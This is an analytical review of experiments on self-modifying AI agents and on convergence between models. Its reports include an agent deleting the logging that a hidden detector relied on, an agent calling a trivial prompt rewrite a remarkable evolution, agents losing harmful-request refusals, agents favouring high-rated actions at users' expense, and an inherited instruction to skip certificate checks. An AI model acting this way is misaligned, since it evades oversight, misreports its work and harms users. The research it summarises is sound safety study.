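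Even a well-established convergence among models would have ordinary explanations. Developers train the models on much of the same internet text and train them to be similar kinds of polite assistant. Some models also learn from other models' outputs, which can carry preferences in unexpected ways. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also developed a stronger preference for owls, but only if both had started from the same base model.

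### Convergence inside the networks

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, its representation, and the lists for similar things tend to lie close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, these arrangements converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data the networks learned from. They tested this by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in two networks. Better language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had seen only text and the vision models only images. The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

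Later tests have given the hypothesis mixed support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two arrangements had little in common. But they tested only text models with overlapping sources. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but image and text models still tended to place the same items near each other.

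I think that surviving part is fair evidence of a limited shared direction, because images and captions are different data about the same world. But it concerns what networks represent, so we can infer little from it about goals. The paperclip agent and the proof agent could represent the world in the same way and still pursue different goals. At most, shared categories might make their goals shift in similar ways when they learn new physics.

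### Comparisons that would tell the explanations apart

A common grasp of reality should lead models to the same right answers, but there is no obvious reason for it to lead them to the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that shared data and methods account for part of the resemblance between models, although some wrong answers are also more tempting than others.

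Experiments could separate the explanations better than leaderboards can:

- To test for one underlying ability, train a model further on a single skill and see whether unrelated skills improve. Epoch AI suggests a cheaper version, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and check whether the general factor still predicts the scores. The difficulty is that outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.
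- To remove the effect of models copying one another, train only on text from before chatbots were common. To remove shared data as well, give two models sources that don't overlap.
- To deal with the choice of benchmarks, have people outside the field draw tasks at random from a long list of jobs and hobbies, and keep the tasks on which better models do worse.

To test whether values converge, researchers would need a different experiment. They could give two copies of a small model different goals, then make both much more capable with further training that rewards neither goal. Each copy would get different training material, so that shared material couldn't make their goals more alike. Land's view implies that the goals would move toward each other, and Taylor's that they would change without converging. If both copies kept their goals without special effort from the researchers, that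 would support Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality.

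## Experiments with models that modify themselves

The most direct evidence comes from AI systems that edit their own code, instructions or weights. Researchers can change or remove the score that such a system works towards and compare the results. The experiments differ most in who decides whether an edit is an improvement.

### Edits judged by a fixed test

A Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes anything, and hardly any useful edit to a real AI system comes with one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that passes tasks to a language model and lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats a loop:

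1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts some programming tasks, ten at first and more if it does well.
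5. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model never changed, and the gains came from better ways of using it, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

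The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. The paperclip agent in the opening case would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the edits. Performance improved at first, but then the improvement slowed, so agents that were better at programming also seemed to be better at making the edits.

They then tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the other benchmark. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

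| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in the run | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, using the agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, using the agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Some of the gain carried over every time, as we would expect if careful editing and second attempts help with almost any programming task. The agent from the SWE-bench run did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on it, but the agent from the Polyglot run gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The two runs used different language models to attempt the tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Every test involved programming, so the results support a shared direction only among programming goals.

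### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents good at programming tasks are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is only roughly true. The scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with how productive those parents' lines of descendants were.

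Their own system rates an agent by its *clade*, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up the tests that the agent and its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have taken. Suppose agent A passes 30 tests out of 50, but its descendants pass only 20 out of 100. Its rating is 50/150, or 33 per cent. Agent B passes only 20 out of 50, but its descendants pass 60 out of 100, so its rating is 53 per cent. The system would probably choose B as the next parent, though A is the better programmer. (This is a rough, finite relative of Harris's lineage exponent.)

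These ratings correlated with later productivity at 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. On SWE-bench, the system also found a better agent than the earlier methods had, in less than half the processor time. That agent evolved with a small model, GPT-5 mini. When Wang and colleagues moved it to GPT-5 and a related set of tasks, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

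Being good at a task and being good at improving are therefore partly separate abilities, as they were for the bacterial strains that started slowly but later took over one of Lenski's flasks. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring models would sometimes discard a line with more potential to improve.

### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine turns an agent's past results into an instruction about what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that routine too. They also gave their agents tasks outside programming: predicting which research papers would be accepted, designing reward functions for robots, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Skill at reviewing papers needn't make a program better at editing code, so a system that improves at both has to improve at each separately.

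The agents improved in each of these areas, and on Polyglot they gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. Zhang and colleagues also took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce graders for mathematics. These agents were still good at producing improved agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the program that makes the edits rather than the part that does the tasks. Among other changes, the agents had started to keep a lasting memory and to track how well earlier versions performed.

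I think this is the best experimental evidence so far for goal-neutral improvement. Keeping a record of which changes worked should help the paperclip agent as much as the proof agent. The result is limited because people supplied the score in every area, and an agent with no such score would have less to record. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, since the tasks, language models and evaluation methods stayed fixed.

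We can't learn much about value drift from any of these three systems. The researchers set the score, and the language models' weights, where any final goals would presumably be, never changed. Agents could still find ways around a score. Pu and colleagues describe a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine that aimed to stop agents from making false claims about using tools. One candidate removed the logging that a hidden detector depended on, without changing the behaviour. An agent can exploit this kind of gap between a score and its purpose without any change in its goals.

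### Same score, different values

A score determines which program is better, but not how to write one. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether an agent's working values affect the program it ends up with. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over fifteen sessions of up to half an hour, each starting from the code the previous session had saved. The agent read a short statement of values before each session.

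The four statements followed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four broad types of human values. Agents given the statement for openness to change, for example, read that they should "prefer the bold transformation" to a safe tweak, and those given the one for conservation read that they should reuse proven approaches. One control group got no values statement, and another read unrelated text of about the same length. Each group did ten runs on each of six tasks, and Liang and colleagues scored the finished programs on data the agents had never seen.

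Each effect is the chance that a run with a given statement beats a run with no values, minus the chance that it loses. If there are no ties, an effect of +0.38 means the run with the statement wins about 69 per cent of the time. The table gives the effect across all six tasks, then for three of them: an ALE-Bench contest problem about drawing a polygon, packing circles into a square, and the sliding-tile game 2048.

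| Statement | All tasks | Polygon | Circles | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | −0.64 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | +0.30 | +0.56 | −0.88 |
| Unrelated text | −0.06 | +0.12 | −0.26 | −0.50 |

Openness helped on five of the six tasks, so it is a reasonable candidate for a trait that serves many goals. Self-transcendence helped with circles but did badly at 2048, so its usefulness depended on the task. The results for single tasks warrant some caution, though, because even the unrelated text seems to have made agents worse at 2048.

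The benefit of openness also depended on the model. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the polygon task with two cheaper models. Openness still beat conservation on Claude Sonnet but did only about as well on Claude Haiku, so a bold rewrite is probably a good idea only for an agent that can carry it out.

Even with the strong model, openness usually led to longer and more complicated programs. On the two tasks where AI reviewers rated the code, they found the openness agent's code harder to maintain on average. A customer who expected to maintain the code for ten years might therefore prefer the conservation agent, even though the openness agent scored higher.

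The programs started out similar and diverged. By the end of the polygon task, every openness agent was searching over freely shaped regions, while every conservation agent was still adjusting a row of columns. This resembles the opening case of the paperclip and proof agents, except that here all the agents had the same goal. Lineages can evidently diverge because of how they work as well as because of their goals.

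How far the agents diverge depends on how much they can change. When Liang and colleagues gave the 2048 agents a fixed game engine and let them adjust only its settings, the differences between the groups shrank by more than half.

### When agents rewrite their values

Liang and colleagues also ran a version of the polygon task in which agents could edit their value statements as they worked. With fixed values, the groups' average final scores had ranged from about 512,000 for conservation to 572,000 for openness. With editable values, they ranged from 537,000 to 557,000, a third of the earlier spread. Most statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

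The revised value statements filled up with advice about polygons, which looks more like adaptation to one task's score than convergence on a goal-neutral standard. Such a standard should help with other tasks too, but Liang and colleagues did not test the revised statements on any others.

I doubt that the agents managed even that very well. The average final score across the six groups fell slightly, from about 548,000 to 546,000. Conservation improved, but openness, self-enhancement, self-transcendence and the unrelated text all ended lower, though only the fall for openness was statistically significant. If the agents had been converging on better values, even just for drawing polygons, the average should have risen. The group with no values had started at about 550,000, so another explanation is that each revision diluted the original statement until the agents went back to the model's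 usual way of working.

Researchers could test these explanations by having the agents keep their values and move to a new task. Goal-neutral values should still help there, but values fitted to the polygon score should not. Researchers could also give half the agents the opposite score, so that they had to draw the worst polygon they could. If both halves still ended up with similar values, the cause would have to be something they shared other than the score, most obviously the language model.

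The statements concern methods. Every agent was trying to get a high score throughout, and Bostrom would expect an agent to change its instrumental goals, including its methods, as it learns. Giving up on the polygon to pursue something else would have been closer to value drift.

### When models decide what "better" means

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) removed the outside score. Six language models each started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). In each round, a model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov gave the model one of three instructions: to do anything or nothing, to become happier, or to become better in whatever sense it chose. Each combination of model and instruction was run three times, for a total of 54 runs, most of them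 limited to 20 rounds.

Whether a run ended depended more on the model than on the instruction. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in all nine of their runs, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped.

Stroganov tested whether the changes were improvements by auditing a sample from the runs where the model was instructed to become better. For each change, the same model answered a test question once with the older prompt and once with the newer one. The model, running under the older prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each. It therefore judged each change by the standard of the version that had made it. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

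| Model | Runs declared finished | Newer better | Older better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(Gemini-3 Pro is missing from the audit because Google no longer offered the model.)

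GPT-4o rewrote its prompt repeatedly, but its own judge could detect no difference. In one round it replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a remarkable evolution. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, mostly by making them longer and less concrete. Claude Opus did best, but most of its wins came from writing a first prompt. Of the six comparisons involving later changes by either Claude model, two favoured the newer version, two favoured the older one, and two were too close to call.

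A system may therefore make a series of changes that it rates as improvements and end up no better. The models also worked in a way that made it easy to mistake chance differences for improvements. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations for any consideration of whether a difference was due to chance, and found none. Claude Opus did, however, discard 72 per cent of its drafts, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o.

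Instructed to become happier, Gemini gave itself a new persona in nearly every round and explained what had been wrong with the previous one. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because managing a garden is a burden. Within a few rounds it had returned to the Weaver. Gemini's preferences among personas seem to have been close to circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller among cities.

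### Which values lasted

Stroganov also examined the values expressed in the prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. They were usually in the first prompt, and GPT-4o kept them through a hundred revisions. Other values appeared and later disappeared. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model used vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty and later dropped it.

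The shared values probably didn't come from self-modification. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, with no rewriting, and each model's final prompts resembled its own direct answers more than they resembled any other model's answers. All six models had already been trained as helpful assistants, so we'd expect them to share some core values whether or not rewriting pushes values in any direction.

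Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that models wrote when free to do as they liked, and found no mention of domination, manipulation or seeking power. Because nothing in these runs competed with anything else, the result hardly tests the argument from selection made by followers of Land, who might have predicted some movement towards power or keeping options open.

The instruction did change how models described their role. Averaged over the models, 99 per cent of prompts mentioned the user when the task was to become better, compared with 31 per cent when it was to become happier. Claude Sonnet cut one of its happiness prompts to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

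These results cover only what the models wrote. A model could keep the word "honesty" in its prompt for a hundred versions while becoming less honest, or drop the word and stay just as honest, and Stroganov didn't measure whether the models' honesty changed. The weights also stayed fixed, so the same network judged version 1 and version 100. The design is therefore a weak test of value drift, though it might show how the models prefer to describe their values.

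### Safety after self-improvement

Some experiments do measure conduct, and several have found that it gets worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they had improved themselves in ordinary ways. One coding agent, built on a large Qwen model, worked through a set of programming tasks three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before this process to 54.4 per cent when it could see its notes. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

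Nobody had rewarded the agent for helping with harmful requests, and its weights hadn't changed. The notes about how to finish tasks probably made it more inclined to finish the next one, whatever it was. If so, removing the notes should bring the refusals back. That result would mean the model behaves differently in a new context, which is a real danger to users but weak evidence that its goals have changed.

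An agent can also draw the wrong conclusions from its memory of past successes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent had a record of past actions and the ratings they received. A customer-service agent might see that refunds had earned good ratings and start to offer them to people who hadn't asked. One medical agent advised deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did whatever had scored well, at the expense of the user or the business.

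These cases resemble the company with its monthly renewals, except that here the agent itself selects from its own memories. Shao and colleagues made up most of the records to test this weakness, so the 60 per cent doesn't measure how often agents would form such habits on their own.

Value drift is a more serious possibility when weights change. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented, and every one became less safe. Safety declined gradually in the two models that the researchers checked every ten steps over 200 steps of training. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions it had previously turned down, and no longer avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords.

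That last failure would be odd for an agent with a new goal, since handing over passwords serves few goals. It looks more like forgetting, as when Lenski's bacteria lost abilities that selection had stopped maintaining. Refusals could disappear in the same way, because training on coding tasks does nothing to preserve them. To show that a final goal had changed, researchers would need to find the model working towards something new in situations where neither its instructions nor its training rewarded it. These tests measure how often a model avoids harm, so they can't distinguish forgetting from a changed goal.

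Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write or download their own tools. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93 per cent of the time. Both rates are alarming, but neither comes from comparing the same agent before and after it changed, so they are better evidence of poor judgement about code than of drift.

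Later studies suggest that the direction of change depends on what an agent learns from. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which a web-browsing agent accumulated memories of harmless tasks. Memories of carrying out tasks made it more likely to act unsafely, while memories of refusing made it safer but also led it to turn down reasonable requests. In another study, a model trained on safety tasks it had written and graded itself. After one round, it scored better on safety tests without losing general ability. Safety suffers when the tasks and the score leave it out, but self-improvement doesn't seem to reduce safety inherently.

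The standard of judgement can also change. Pu and colleagues developed an agent's skills and its evaluator together. After they removed the fixed reference points, a measure of report quality began to pass almost everything, even though a separate score for the agent's skills was improving. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the example of the paperclip agent that started counting staples, because later versions of the agent faced a different standard from earlier ones. However, the change was in the evaluator's standard, and the experiment does not show what the agent itself wanted.

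We also have some evidence that a harmful change can outlast its cause. Roesner and Kohno, whose work Pu and colleagues summarise, added some bad tasks to a hyperagent's benchmark that used websites with unverified security certificates. The part of the program that makes edits then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions of the program inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Skipping the checks had helped with the bad tasks, and nothing in the clean ones penalised it. An engineer could find and delete this instruction because it was a line of text, but the same habit would be much harder to find if a model had learned it in its weights.
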